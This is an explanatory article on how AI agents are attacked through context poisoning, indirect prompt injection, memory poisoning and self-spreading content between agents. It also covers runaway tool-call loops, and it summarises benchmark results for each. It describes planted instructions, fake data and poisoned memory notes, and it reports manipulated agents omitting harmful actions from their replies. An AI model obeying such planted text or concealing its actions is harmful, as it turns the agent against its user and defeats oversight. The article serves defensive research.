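# Context Poisoning and Runaway Tool-Call Loops in AI Agents

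## What does an agent's context contain, and how does its loop run?

An AI agent is a large language model (LLM) run in a program that lets it call tools repeatedly to carry out a task. The tools might search the web, read a mailbox, edit files or send messages. Anthropic's guide *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop". Agents are prone to two related failures. In context poisoning, false or malicious text enters the material the model reads and distorts its later decisions. In a runaway loop, the agent keeps making costly calls and no effective limit stops it. Both failures arise from an agent's ordinary working cycle.

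A language model by itself can only produce text, so it can write that a calendar needs checking but cannot open the calendar. A surrounding program, called the host, carries out such actions for it. The host sends the model some text, and the model responds with either a message for the user or a tool call, which is a structured request that names a tool and gives the details the tool needs. If the response contains a tool call, the host runs the tool, adds the result to the text and sends all of it back to the model. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes this cycle for Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. GitHub's *The agent loop* describes the same cycle for the Copilot agent, with the host as a "purely mechanical" part that runs the tools the model requests and then calls the model again.

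An agent's context is everything the model receives for one decision. Peleg Pelc, Kaminka and Goldberg (2026) point out in *A Language for Describing Agentic LLM Contexts* that calls to a model are independent, so the context must include whatever the model needs to know about the agent's past. The model keeps nothing between calls, so the host has to send the whole context each time. It usually includes instructions, the history of earlier steps and their results, material from long-term memory, and the available tools. It often includes a plan or a list of goals too.

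### One task in three turns

Suppose a user asks an agent to find an hour next week for a meeting with a colleague, Dana, who has already emailed the times that work for her. The host gives the model a tool for searching email and another for reading the calendar. A turn is one call to the model plus the tool calls it leads to.

In the first turn, the context holds the developer's instructions, the descriptions of the two tools, a note from an earlier session that the user dislikes meetings before ten, and the user's request. The model cannot answer from this, so it produces a tool call to search the mailbox for messages from Dana, and the host runs the search.

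In the second turn, the context holds all of that, plus the model's tool call and the text of Dana's email, which offers Tuesday afternoon or Thursday morning. The model requests the calendar for those two days, and the host reads it.

By the third turn, the context also contains the second tool call and the calendar. Tuesday afternoon is full and Thursday is free from nine to twelve, so the model proposes Thursday at ten. Its output contains no tool call, so the host shows the message to the user and the loop ends.

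The context now has eight parts and at least four authors. The developer wrote the instructions and the tool descriptions, the user wrote the request, the model wrote the tool calls and probably the note, and Dana wrote the email. Anyone who can send the user an invitation may have written part of the calendar.

Real tasks often run longer. The documentation for Anthropic's Agent SDK, a kit for building agents, gives an example in which an agent repairs failing software tests in four turns. The agent first runs the tests and gets three failures, then reads two files, then edits one and reruns the tests, and finally reports. A larger job can take dozens of tool calls, and Bolin says it could take hundreds.

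### Tools and the Model Context Protocol

A tool's description is the model's main source of information about it. Many agents connect to tools through a shared standard, the Model Context Protocol, in which each tool has a name, usually a plain-language description, and a schema, which formally specifies the inputs it accepts. A calendar tool might have the name "read_calendar", a one-sentence description, and two inputs, a start date and an end date. The host gets a list of tools from the server that provides them and puts their descriptions in the context. When the model requests a tool, the host sends the tool's name and inputs to the server, which returns a result.

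Anthropic introduced the protocol in 2024 (Granados, 2026). By the release of 28 July 2026, developers were downloading its main software kits nearly half a billion times a month (Model Context Protocol, 2026). That release removed sessions from the protocol. A server that has to keep track of something between calls, such as a shopping basket, can return an identifier, which the model must copy into its next request. The context then carries part of the program's working state as well as the conversation.

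The specification lets the model choose which tool to call. It recommends, but does not require, that a human always be able to refuse a call. It does require the host to treat annotations, a tool's claims about its own behaviour, as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. Bolin adds that Codex confines only its own command-line tool to a sandbox, a restricted environment. Tools provided through the protocol must supply their own safeguards.

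### Memory and compression

Every model has a context window, the maximum number of tokens (words or pieces of words) it can handle in one call. When the history approaches that maximum, the host compresses it, usually by replacing older messages with a summary that the model writes. Anthropic warns that this may lose specific instructions from early in a session, and advises developers to keep lasting rules in a file that the host adds to every request.

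The summary combines material from every source. *Context engineering* (He, 2026) lists the user's messages, the model's replies, tool results and even earlier summaries among the summary's inputs. After compression, a claim from Dana's email and a statement by the user may appear together in the model's own words. A lighter method replaces only old tool results with short placeholders. The context still records each call, so the model can repeat one if it needs the data.

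Long-term memory keeps information outside the context. The agent writes notes to storage, such as the one about meetings before ten, and they return to the context in a later session or after a compression. For example, He's demonstration agent compares eight documents of about 41,000 tokens each and uses such notes so that a second session can build on the findings of the first.

### The ReAct pattern

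Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, worked out the design that most agents still follow. Researchers already had models that reasoned in writing before they answered, and models that chose actions. ReAct, short for reasoning and acting, interleaves the two. At step t the agent receives an observation oₜ and picks an action aₜ according to a policy π(aₜ | cₜ), where the context cₜ is the whole record so far:

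cₜ = (o₁, a₁, …, oₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ)

Let A be the set of actions available in the environment, such as searching an encyclopedia. ReAct expands this set to Â = A ∪ L, where L is the space of language. An action âₜ from L, called a "thought", does not affect the outside world, so it returns no observation. It only lengthens the context, cₜ₊₁ = (cₜ, âₜ), and thereby influences later actions. In the meeting task, a thought after the second tool call might be that Tuesday will not work and only Thursday is left.

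The researchers prompted PaLM-540B, a Google model of the time, with a few worked examples. In ALFWorld, a text game of household errands, the best ReAct trial completed 71% of tasks, compared with 45% for the best trial without thoughts. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that each draw on two or more Wikipedia passages, ReAct answered 27.4% correctly, slightly more than acting without thoughts (25.7%) but less than reasoning without tools (29.4%).

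Yao and colleagues also labelled a sample of the HotpotQA attempts by hand and attributed 47% of ReAct's failures to faulty reasoning. This category included frequent cases in which the model repeated its previous thoughts and actions and could not get out of the loop. They suspected that the procedure for choosing each next word was the cause, but did not test this. They capped each attempt at seven steps because more steps did not improve the results. Repetition and step limits therefore both date back to the first work on ReAct. PaLM is long out of date, but *When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) names five current frameworks for building agents that have adopted the ReAct pattern.

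### Two properties of the cycle

The model receives instructions and data as one stream of text. Peleg Pelc and colleagues describe the context as a linear sequence of pieces of information, which current interfaces pack into messages labeled system, user, assistant or tool. Bolin explains that this role indicates how much weight the content should have, with system messages given the most. But the model has to apply that weighting as it processes the text, and the host cannot enforce it.

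The label also doesn't reliably identify the author. Anthropic's kit returns tool results in a message of the "user" type, and GitHub's host can add automatic reminders in the user's role when it runs unattended. Dana's email reaches the model in the same stream as the user's request, and if it contained an order, the model would have to distinguish that order from the user's own instructions. Attackers exploit this through indirect prompt injection, which means planting instructions in material that the agent will read.

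Each output can also become part of the next input. In ReAct's formula, the context cₜ includes the previous action aₜ₋₁. In Codex, the old prompt is an exact prefix of the new one. OpenAI's engineers keep it that way so that Codex can reuse earlier computation. Without that reuse, the amount of computation would climb steeply over a long conversation. Until the host compresses the history, whatever the model wrote in turn two is still in the context in turn twenty. An agent needs this history to keep track of a long task, but a wrong inference or a false sentence from a web page also stays in the context and can serve as evidence for every later decision.

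### How an agent stops

Most agents stop when the model produces a reply without a tool call. The host can detect this automatically, but such a reply does not show that the task is done. It may be the answer, a question for the user, or a statement that the model could not complete the task.

Some agents also let the model declare the task complete. ReAct had an action for submitting a final answer, and GitHub gives Copilot's model a dedicated tool for declaring completion. When Copilot runs unattended and the loop ends without such a declaration, the host adds a message telling the model to continue and not to declare completion while errors or open questions remain, then restarts the loop. This is a sensible guard against giving up early, but it removes one of the usual ways for the loop to end.

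An outside check, rather than the working model, can decide when to stop. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, a user can set a goal with a completion condition. Each time the agent is about to hand back control, a model checks whether the condition holds, and the agent resumes work if it does not. OpenAI's Codex also has goals, and OpenAI advises users to define how the agent should validate its progress and when it should stop. The value of such a check depends on the condition. A program can check whether all the tests pass, but a condition such as "the report is clear" requires one model call to judge another's output.

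A bound is a limit on steps, time, tokens or money that stops the loop whatever the model decides. None of these exits is a bound. According to Anthropic's documentation, a loop without limits runs until Claude finishes on its own, which suits a narrow task but can take a long time on a request such as "improve this codebase". A bound ensures that the loop ends, but the loop may end before the task is done. In the test-repair example, a limit of two turns would have stopped the agent before it edited anything.

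### What "context poisoning" and "loop" mean

Security specialists use "context poisoning" to mean an attack. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, lists it as *AI Agent Context Poisoning* (AML.T0080) in ATLAS, a catalogue of techniques against AI systems. The entry describes an adversary who manipulates the context to influence an agent's answers or actions, persistently changing its behaviour. How long the change lasts depends on where the text is stored. MITRE's *Memory* covers changes to long-term memory, which carry over into future sessions, and its *Thread* covers changes that last for the rest of one conversation. In a channel that several people share, one person's malicious message can affect how the agent deals with the others.

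Developers often use the term when there is no attacker. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's technical report on that model, uses it for a problem with an agent that played a Pokémon game. Misinformation about the state of the game got into the agent's goals and summary, where it could take a very long time to undo, and the agent could become fixated on impossible or irrelevant goals. The essay *Managing Your Context is the Key to Successful Agents* (2025) extends the term to any hallucination or other error that enters the context and that the agent keeps referring to.

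The two uses of the term differ in where the false content comes from, which affects the remedy. For example, a filter on incoming email won't remove a false goal that the agent wrote itself. Once the text is in the context, though, it works in much the same way, so context poisoning can be defined in both cases as false or malicious content in the context that distorts later decisions.

"Loop" has three senses. The agent loop is the normal cycle of reading the context, reasoning, acting and adding the result, and every agent has one. A repeated call is a tool call identical to an earlier one that returns the same result and so adds no information, as when the scheduling agent reads Thursday's calendar again while the first reading is still in its context. A runaway loop is an agent loop that keeps making costly calls with no effective limit to stop it. Hou and colleagues, who call this an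 "infinite agentic loop", stress that the fault is the lack of an effective bound on the path back to the next costly call, not looping itself. A runaway loop need not contain any repeated calls, since an agent can send a search engine a slightly different query every time. Repeated calls can also occur without a runaway loop, as when an agent with a limit of ten turns reads the same calendar three times, which wastes money but doesn't keep the agent from stopping.

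## How can text an agent reads steer what it does next?

In the scheduling example, Dana's email contained only the times that suited her. Suppose a stranger also emails the user, mentions Dana by name, and asks the agent for copies of the user's other messages. The agent's search for Dana returns both emails. If the model acts on the stranger's request, its next tool call sends the messages out, and the stranger has used the agent without having access to it. This is an indirect prompt injection, and it happens in three steps.

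The attacker's text first has to enter the context. An attacker can send it, as here, or leave it where the agent is likely to look, such as a web page, a shared document or a public code repository. A tool's description can also carry the text, which then reaches the model before the agent looks anything up. *SoK* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a review of attacks on agents, adds that a tool's description can do harm without containing any instructions. Agents often choose a tool by how closely its description matches the request, so a well-matched description can lead them to choose a malicious tool over a legitimate one.

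Next, the model treats part of the text as an instruction. Labeling the message "tool" cannot prevent this. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that the planted passage competes with the developer's and the user's instructions for the model's attention, the internal weighting that determines how much each part of the context influences the next word. Two detectors in the survey watch for attention shifting from the developer's instructions to the planted passage.

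Finally, a tool call carries out the effect. The host receives a well-formed request from the model, as it does in most turns, and runs it with whatever permissions the agent has. Yang and colleagues give the example of an agent booking a flight and a hotel for a conference in Berlin. It searches for hotels and finds a blog that claims one of them offers a corporate discount through an outside service. The agent then downloads and runs software that the blog suggests. The agent fetched the attacker's software itself because it seemed to serve the task, without anyone breaking into the model or the company's computers.

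A model shouldn't ignore every instruction it finds in a tool result, because users often want it to follow them. Someone who asks an agent to install a program, for example, expects it to follow the program's installation instructions. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) therefore treats prompt injection as a family of attacks whose properties depend on the user's task and the surrounding system as well as on the planted words. The same sentence in a file can be an attack if the user asked for a summary, but a legitimate instruction if the user asked the agent to do what the file says.

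### The first demonstrations

Early prompt injections came from users, who typed them into a chatbot to get around its rules. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the indirect form, in which an attacker who never touches the chatbot targets its user through text the model retrieves. They compared a model that processes retrieved text to a computer that runs code from an unknown source, and used the comparison to work out what an attacker might achieve, including data theft, fraud, the spread of malware, distorted answers and denial of service.

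Greshake and colleagues tested whether web pages could steer Bing Chat, a publicly available chatbot running on GPT-4. From a sidebar in Microsoft's Edge browser, the chatbot could read the page that the user had open. Instructions on the page influenced it even when the user could not see them. The researchers also found that a manipulated model might misreport search results, show sources selectively, or run further searches for evidence in favour of a planted claim. They wrote that effective mitigations were lacking. They staged these attacks themselves, so the results show that the product was vulnerable, but not that anyone had used the weakness to harm its users.

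EchoLeak, a later case included in the survey by Wang and colleagues, involved a data leak. Pavan Reddy and Aditya Gujral described it in 2025 as the first real-world "zero-click" prompt injection exploit in a production system. A zero-click attack requires no action by the victim, whereas Bing Chat's users had to open the attacker's page.

### Why the cause is hard to find afterwards

Planted text stays in the agent's context, so it can influence a tool call made after a dozen harmless ones. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) notes that the delay could be longer if a user gives an agent several tasks in one session, because the text might have no effect until a task gives the agent the tools needed to follow it.

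The model computes each output from the entire context, so a log of the session shows the order of events but not which passage led to which call. If the host has since compressed the history, the summary may not even show that a sentence came from a stranger's email. Some of the defences that Wang and colleagues survey infer a likely cause afterwards, either by asking a second model or by picking the tool result that most resembles the suspicious call.

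Users have more trouble detecting manipulation than investigators do because they usually see only the agent's final reply. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, point out that a manipulated model may leave the harmful action out of that reply or invent a plausible reason for it. Most agent programs display a history of tool calls, but according to the paper, these histories are too long and complex for people to inspect effectively.

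### Falsehoods that give no orders

An attacker can steer an agent with false information alone, without giving it any instruction. Suppose the stranger sends the user a fake invitation that fills Thursday morning in the calendar. The agent reads the calendar, concludes that neither day works and tells Dana so. It has done what the user asked, but its answer is wrong because the invitation was fake.

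Wang and colleagues describe several ways false data can steer an agent. If the user's request contains a condition, such as moving an event indoors if rain is likely, a false weather report leads the agent to make the wrong choice. If the agent has to copy an account number from a document into a payment, a false number sends the money to the wrong person. In both cases the agent uses the right tool for the right purpose, so a check on which tools it may use doesn't catch the problem. A filter that looks for commands in incoming text also misses it, because the false data contains no commands.

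In Salesforce's *Poisoning the Well*, researchers tested search agents running on two open-weight models, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, with 641 difficult questions that each require a series of searches. For each question, they fabricated an authoritative-sounding document that supported a particular wrong answer. When they put this document straight into the search results, the agents gave the planted answer about 80% of the time. It made little difference whether the document appeared in the first search or the fifth.

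In a more realistic version, the researchers hid the fabricated documents among more than 100,000 clean ones, so the agent would not necessarily find them. The larger model gave the planted answer to 22.9% of the questions, and its accuracy fell from 21.9% to 9.0%. It still gave the planted answer to 18.5% of the questions when the documents supported only separate facts from the question, as they might if the attacker did not know exactly what the user would ask.

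After encountering a planted document, the agents also searched less and reported more confidence in their answers. They switched from looking for an answer to looking for evidence to support the one they had, and often gave that answer even when they found none. A user who relied on the agents' stated confidence would therefore have trusted the poisoned answers more than the clean ones.

The 80% figure probably doesn't carry over to easier questions. The researchers used only questions that at least one of four other models had already got wrong, and they used those wrong answers as the planted ones. Even without an attack, the larger model answered barely a fifth of the questions correctly. An agent that can work out the right answer has a reason to doubt a false document, but these agents usually couldn't work it out.

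### How AgentDojo measures planted instructions

Many later studies of injection use AgentDojo, a benchmark by Debenedetti and colleagues. It simulates four settings in which an agent works: an office with email, calendar and file storage; the workplace chat service Slack; a travel agency; and a bank. The tools change the simulated data, so an email the agent sends remains there afterward.

Each setting has a list of user tasks, such as paying a bill or summarising a day's appointments, and a list of goals for the attacker, which range from sending an unwanted email to stealing a security code. There are 97 user tasks, the longest of which take up to 18 tool calls, and 27 attacker goals. The benchmark pairs every user task with every goal in the same setting:

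(40 × 6) + (21 × 5) + (20 × 7) + (16 × 9) = 629 cases

for the office, Slack, travel and bank settings in that order. In each case it places the attacker's text somewhere that an outsider could plausibly write to and that the agent has to read for the user's task.

AgentDojo produces three scores:

- Benign utility is the share of user tasks that the agent completes when there is no attack.
- Utility under attack is the share of the 629 cases in which the agent completes the user's task and causes none of the harm the attacker wanted.
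- Targeted attack success rate is the share of cases in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal.

A fixed program scores each run by inspecting the simulated data afterward, for instance to see whether money has moved. Debenedetti and colleagues decided against using a language model as the judge because text that fooled the agent might also fool the judge.

The scores from 2024 are out of date, but they show how to interpret later ones. The researchers used one general-purpose attack and made one attempt per case. GPT-4o completed 69.0% of the user tasks without an attack and 50.1% under attack, and it carried out the attacker's goal in 47.7% of cases. The attack success rate was 33.9% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 11.3% for Claude 3 Opus. Command R+ had the lowest rate, about 1%, but it could complete only a quarter of the user tasks even without an attack. More capable models tended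 to be easier to attack, probably because weak models often fail at the attacker's task too. A low attack success rate therefore suggests that an agent is secure only if the agent also performs well on user tasks.

The success rate also depended on the setting and the attack. Against GPT-4o, attacks in the Slack setting succeeded 92% of the time, perhaps because outsiders had written much of what the agent read there. One goal in the travel setting was never achieved. It required two unrelated harmful actions, and the agent often did only one of them. Three other phrasings of the attack, taken from earlier work or written for comparison, each succeeded in fewer than 6% of cases, so a test using only those three would have made GPT-4o look fairly secure.

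Researchers have since enlarged AgentDojo. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) counts more than 900 pairs of tasks and goals, and *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) used AgentDojo to test 13 models from six providers. Wang and colleagues object that the user's request fully specifies each AgentDojo task, so the agent seldom has to decide what to do based on something it reads, and those are the decisions that planted falsehoods corrupt. They built a benchmark, AgentPI, to fill that gap, but tested it only on GPT-4o-mini, so its rates are a poor guide to 2026 models.

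### Attack rates for newer models

Dziemian and colleagues tested newer models against human attackers in a three-week public competition. The security firm Gray Swan hosted it, with the UK AI Security Institute and several developers as partners. The researchers wrote 41 scenarios for agents that use tools, write code or operate a computer through its screen. Each scenario stopped just after the agent had read outside content, and the contestant wrote the part of that content an attacker could control. In most scenarios, an attack counted as a success only if the agent took the harmful action and gave no sign of it in its final reply.

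The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. Attacks succeeded least often against Claude Opus 4.5 (0.5%) and most often against Gemini 2.5 Pro (8.5%). The paper describes its results as an upper bound on this kind of weakness, because contestants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for, advantages a real attacker would seldom have. The agents acted straight after reading the planted text, so the competition did not measure the delayed effects that are hardest to trace.

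These are rates per attempt, and an attacker can usually try again. If every attempt had the same independent probability p of success, the chance of at least one success in k attempts would be

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each attempt has a 0.5% chance of success and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 39%. Real attempts are not independent, so it is better to measure repeated attempts directly. Gray Swan has done this in benchmarks, and The Decoder reports the results in *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* and *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. For Claude Opus 4.6, VentureBeat gives figures from the February 2026 system card, Anthropic's report on its tests of the model.

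| Model | Test | Attempts allowed | Attack success rate | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan benchmark | 1 | 4.7% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan benchmark | 10 | 33.6% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan benchmark | 100 | 63% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no safeguards | 1 | 17.8% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no safeguards | 200 | 78.6% | VentureBeat |
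| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding, no safeguards | 200 | 0% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan general test | 15 | 5.5% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan general test | 15 | 2.0% | The Decoder |

For Opus 4.5, the formula predicts a 99% success rate after 100 attempts, but the actual rate was 63%. This suggests that attacks succeed after a few attempts in some cases and need many more in others. Repeated attempts still help an attacker a lot.

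Opus 4.5's results also depend heavily on what a test counts. Attacks on it succeeded in 0.5% of attempts in the competition, where both amateurs and experts were experimenting, and in 4.7% of attempts in the benchmark, which used attacks that The Decoder describes as very strong. Anthropic reported a rate of about 1% for the model in its browser extension, after adding safeguards to the version it first released. The attacker in that test was a program that got 100 attempts in each environment. Anthropic divided the successes by the total number of attacks, so the share of environments breached within 100 attempts could be higher than 1%. Anthropic wrote that the 1% rate still represents "meaningful risk".

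How often attacks succeed also depends on how the agent works. No attack on Opus 4.6 succeeded in the coding test, but attacks often succeeded when it operated a graphical interface. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) summarises similar results from OpenAI for GPT-5.6. Attacks through tools and outside content worked more often than attacks through the chat window, which seldom worked.

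The newer Claude models in the table do better. According to The Decoder, Opus 5 also resisted all attacks in 129 scenarios in the browser, which had been one of the weakest settings. Even if those scenarios were a random sample of what attackers will try, zero successful attacks in 129 scenarios would be compatible with a true success rate of about 2%. They are not a random sample, because attackers look for whatever the test left out. Gray Swan has kept repeating its competition for this reason, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists rounds up to August 2026.

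The evidence doesn't support a ranking of developers. VentureBeat compared the published results of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta and found that they measure different things. Meta, for example, reports how well its separate guard software performs on AgentDojo, which is little help in predicting how a particular model behaves in a particular product. The evidence indicates that the best models of 2026 nearly always resist a single attempt, and that how often they resist persistent attacks depends heavily on the setting.

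### From one agent to the next

Agents increasingly read what other agents have written. Greshake and colleagues warned in 2023 that an email assistant could read a planted message and send it on to others, like a computer worm. Yang and colleagues call this cycle the "Viral Agent Loop" and stress that it doesn't require a flaw in any program's code. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) measured how far such content travels. They define a mind virus as an idea or goal that leads the agents that adopt it to pass it on.

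In the first setting, six agents worked on a shared programming project for 30 turns each. They could message each other and work on the same files. The researchers wrote an idea into one agent's instructions and allowed that agent only to send messages. They used four kinds of idea, two fairly harmless (the welfare of whales and the welfare of AI systems) and two harmful (the supremacy of one country and the supremacy of AI over humans). An automated search had produced versions of each that spread well. At the end, another model graded each agent's memory file from 0 to 3 on how far it promoted the idea, and only a 3 counted as an infection.

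The harmless ideas generally spread more easily. In one run, agents using Claude Haiku 4.5 left their programming work for a project to translate whale sounds. AI supremacy spread among agents using DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those using Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 or Claude Haiku 4.5. Some of the Gemini agents that adopted the idea wrote files to preserve it. More serious steps were rare, and an agent went as far as sending commands over the network in only one of 20 trials. The ideas spread poorly when the first agent could reach only one colleague, who then had to convince the rest.

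The second setting was a chain of brief meetings. Two agents exchanged messages, then the host wiped their contexts and kept only their files for the next meeting. Each agent had a file of standing instructions, which the host loaded back into its context at every start. If an infected agent passes the content on with probability p at each meeting, the infection grows once each agent meets more than 1/p others.

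Papadopoulos and colleagues tested this with content that called for a specific action, such as advertising a cryptocurrency or deleting the user's files. The first agent infected 61% of the agents it met. Later agents that had stored the content in their standing instructions infected 55%, so the number of infected agents would have grown if each had two meetings on average. Agents that had stored it in another file infected only 17%, mostly because they never mentioned it.

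Broader ideas tended to change as they spread, because each agent retold them in its own words. After some meetings, a message about American dominance had become one about the agents' dependence on their computer's hardware and operating system. It was still spreading, but whoever planted the original message would have gained little.

More capable models were not reliably more resistant. Claude Sonnet 4.6 always refused the content and Gemini 3.1 Pro nearly always did, but GPT-5.4, which had resisted AI supremacy in the first setting, was about as susceptible here as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Agents with work to do passed less on, mainly because the work distracted them. A short warning about self-spreading ideas in the standing instructions was by far the most effective protection. It stopped nearly all infections, even after the researchers reran their search to get around it.

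The high rates come from favourable conditions, where two agents talk directly and the content has been selected over many rounds for that situation. The researchers also built a copy of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where an infected agent had to spread the content through public posts. The same search produced nothing that spread there, because the agents were more suspicious of posts and other posts diluted the message. Only a version that used ordinary malicious software for part of the copying had moderate success, on Gemini 3 Flash. On the real Moltbook, the researchers found several attempts at such content but no evidence that any had spread very successfully.

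## How does poisoned content persist in memory, and do memory defences work?

When a session ends, the host discards the context, normally including any text an attacker planted there. But if the agent has copied that text into long-term memory, it can return to the context days later, which is called memory poisoning. The attacker has to reach the agent only once, and by the time the text causes harm, the email or web page it came from is no longer in the context.

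A poisoned note has to get through three stages. The agent has to write it to memory, a later request has to retrieve it, and the model has to act on it. The chance of harm in a later session is therefore

P(harm) = P(written) × P(retrieved, if written) × P(acted on, if retrieved)

A defence can work by lowering any of the three.

### A false preference, from Monday to Friday

Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, describe these stages formally. In plain notation, let Mₜ be the contents of memory after session t, xₜ the user's request in that session, and Sₜ the full record of the session, including every tool result. When the session ends, the memory system updates itself:

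Mₜ = write(Mₜ₋₁, Sₜ)

Here "write" covers whatever a particular system does, such as extracting facts, merging notes or linking them. When the next session starts, the system selects the notes that seem relevant to the new request, and the host adds them to the context:

Nₜ₊₁ = retrieve(Mₜ, xₜ₊₁)

Finally, the test goal(Sₜ₊₁) returns 1 if the agent's actions and reply in the new session carried out the attacker's goal, and 0 otherwise.

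Suppose on Monday the user asks the scheduling agent to summarise a newsletter about local restaurants. Someone has added to it the false claim that the user likes to hold lunch meetings at the Harbour Café. The agent writes a good summary, so goal(S₁) = 0 and nobody notices a problem. The memory system then extracts facts from the session, and M₁ contains the false café preference alongside the true note that the user dislikes meetings before ten.

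On Friday the user asks for a lunch meeting with Dana. The request resembles the false note, so N₂ includes the note. The newsletter is no longer present, and the model has only a stored preference that looks just like the true one. It books a table at the Harbour Café, and goal(S₂) = 1. The harm here is trivial, but a false invoice address could be stored and used in the same way.

Friday's session also goes into memory, so M₂ contains a record of a lunch at the Harbour Café. That record looks like evidence that the preference is real. Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues use "persistence" to mean that the original note survives, and "propagation" to mean that new notes are derived from it. Deleting the original note does not remove the notes derived from it.

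### Why retrieval ignores trust

Most memory systems look for notes whose meaning is close to that of the request. A small model converts each text into a vector, a list of numbers, so that texts about similar things get vectors that point in similar directions. The similarity of a request q and a note m is the cosine of the angle between their vectors:

sim(q, m) = (q · m) / (|q| |m|)

The system then returns the notes with the highest scores, often the top ten or fifteen. The formula doesn't account for who wrote a note or whether it is true. An attacker who can guess what the user will ask can write a false note that resembles the question, and it may outrank the genuine note.

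Karunanidhi (2026), in *Utility Under Attack*, measured the effect of poisoned memories using LongMemEval, a benchmark that hides the answers to questions in long chat histories. For each of 120 questions, a model wrote three short exchanges that stated a wrong answer in ordinary language, with no instructions or tuning. These exchanges made up 1.2% of the stored memories. A false exchange ranked first for every question, and the agent's accuracy fell from 85% to 30%. The attack had a large advantage because the model that wrote the false exchanges knew the exact questions, which a real attacker would have to guess.

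### AgentPoison, MINJA and a fuller memory

The early attacks relied on stronger assumptions. AgentPoison (2024) assumed that the attacker could write directly to the memory store, and planted entries that a hidden trigger would retrieve. MINJA (2025) needed no such access, but it assumed that all of an agent's users shared one memory. The attacker, an ordinary user, sent queries that led the agent to write the harmful entries itself. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) gives their success rates as at least 80% for AgentPoison, with under 0.1% of entries poisoned, and 76.8% for MINJA.

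Devarangadi Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, suspected that MINJA succeeded largely because the agent's memory was almost empty. They retested the attack on an agent that answers questions about patients' records, where the attacker wants a question about one patient to return another patient's data. With nothing else in memory, the attack succeeded in 62% of trials on GPT-4o-mini and 53% on Llama 3.1 8B. When they first put six legitimate entries into memory, two of them about the patient in question, the success rates fell to about 7% and zero.

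The two models resisted the attack for different reasons. The agent retrieved only the three entries most similar to the question. With GPT-4o-mini, those were usually legitimate entries, and the poison reached the context in only 27% of trials. With Llama, the poison nearly always reached the context, but the model followed the correct examples beside it. When the agent could retrieve ten entries, the attack's success rate rose to 38% on GPT-4o-mini and 27% on Llama.

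Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues conclude that a real hospital system, with far more records, would be much harder to poison. Their evidence is thin, because they tested one pair of patients and two small models, and their agent judged similarity by counting differences in spelling rather than by comparing meaning. In Karunanidhi's experiment, three false notes per question outranked a history of about 250 genuine exchanges. A full memory helps only if the genuine notes resemble the question more closely than the poisoned ones do.

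### How memory systems differ

MemoryDojo compares five memory systems over long sequences of tasks. Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues joined tasks from AgentDojo into 155 sequences, and the tasks in each sequence share one memory. In 93 sequences, all tasks come from one setting, such as banking. Another 31 mix AgentDojo's four settings, and the last 31 also begin with about 50 sessions of harmless conversation. The attacker's text usually appears once, in a tool result in the first task session, and everything afterwards is ordinary work.

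The table gives the results for the single-setting sequences, with an agent running on GPT-5.6 Luna. The last column shows the effect of an automated search that rewrote the attacker's text to suit each memory system.

| Memory system | What it keeps | Sequences where it stored the poison | Later sessions that retrieved the poison | Later sessions that met the attacker's goal | Sequences that met the goal at least once | The same, with tuned text |
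|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | Linked notes | 99% | 90% | 21% | 46% | 71% |
| Memora | Linked facts and episodes | 98% | 86% | 20% | 39% | 67% |
| Letta | Layered memory | 99% | 65% | 15% | 17% | 51% |
| Mem0 | Extracted facts | 61% | 57% | 8% | 15% | 40% |
| Graphiti | Graph of relations | 98% | 33% | 8% | 25% | 30% |

Four of the systems stored the poison almost every time. Mem0 stored it less often, probably because the model that extracts its facts sometimes dropped the attacker's text. The four differed more in how often they retrieved the poison. In one run the researchers inspected, Graphiti had stored the attacker's text word for word, but its search returned only short statements about relations, which omitted the text.

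In four of the systems, the agent acted on the poison in roughly a quarter of the sessions that retrieved it, and with Mem0 in 14%. Tuning raised Letta's rate from 24% to 64%. It also made propagation more common, and the researchers suggest that several notes with the same instruction look like an established practice.

In Letta's untuned results, the attacker's goal was met in 15% of later sessions but only 17% of sequences, which suggests that when the poison worked, it affected most of the tasks that followed. Part of Letta's memory is always in the context, so a poisoned note stored there doesn't have to come up in a search each time. In the mixed sequences, which ran for up to 60 sessions, the poison's influence faded over time in the other four systems but stayed at about 15% of sessions in Letta.

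A history of harmless conversation weakened the attack, as Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues would predict. With this history, even the tuned text had no effect on later tasks in Letta. In Memora it affected only 5% of later sessions, but 45% of the sequences had at least one affected session, so nearly half of the simulated users would still have met the attack.

### Which stage stops current models

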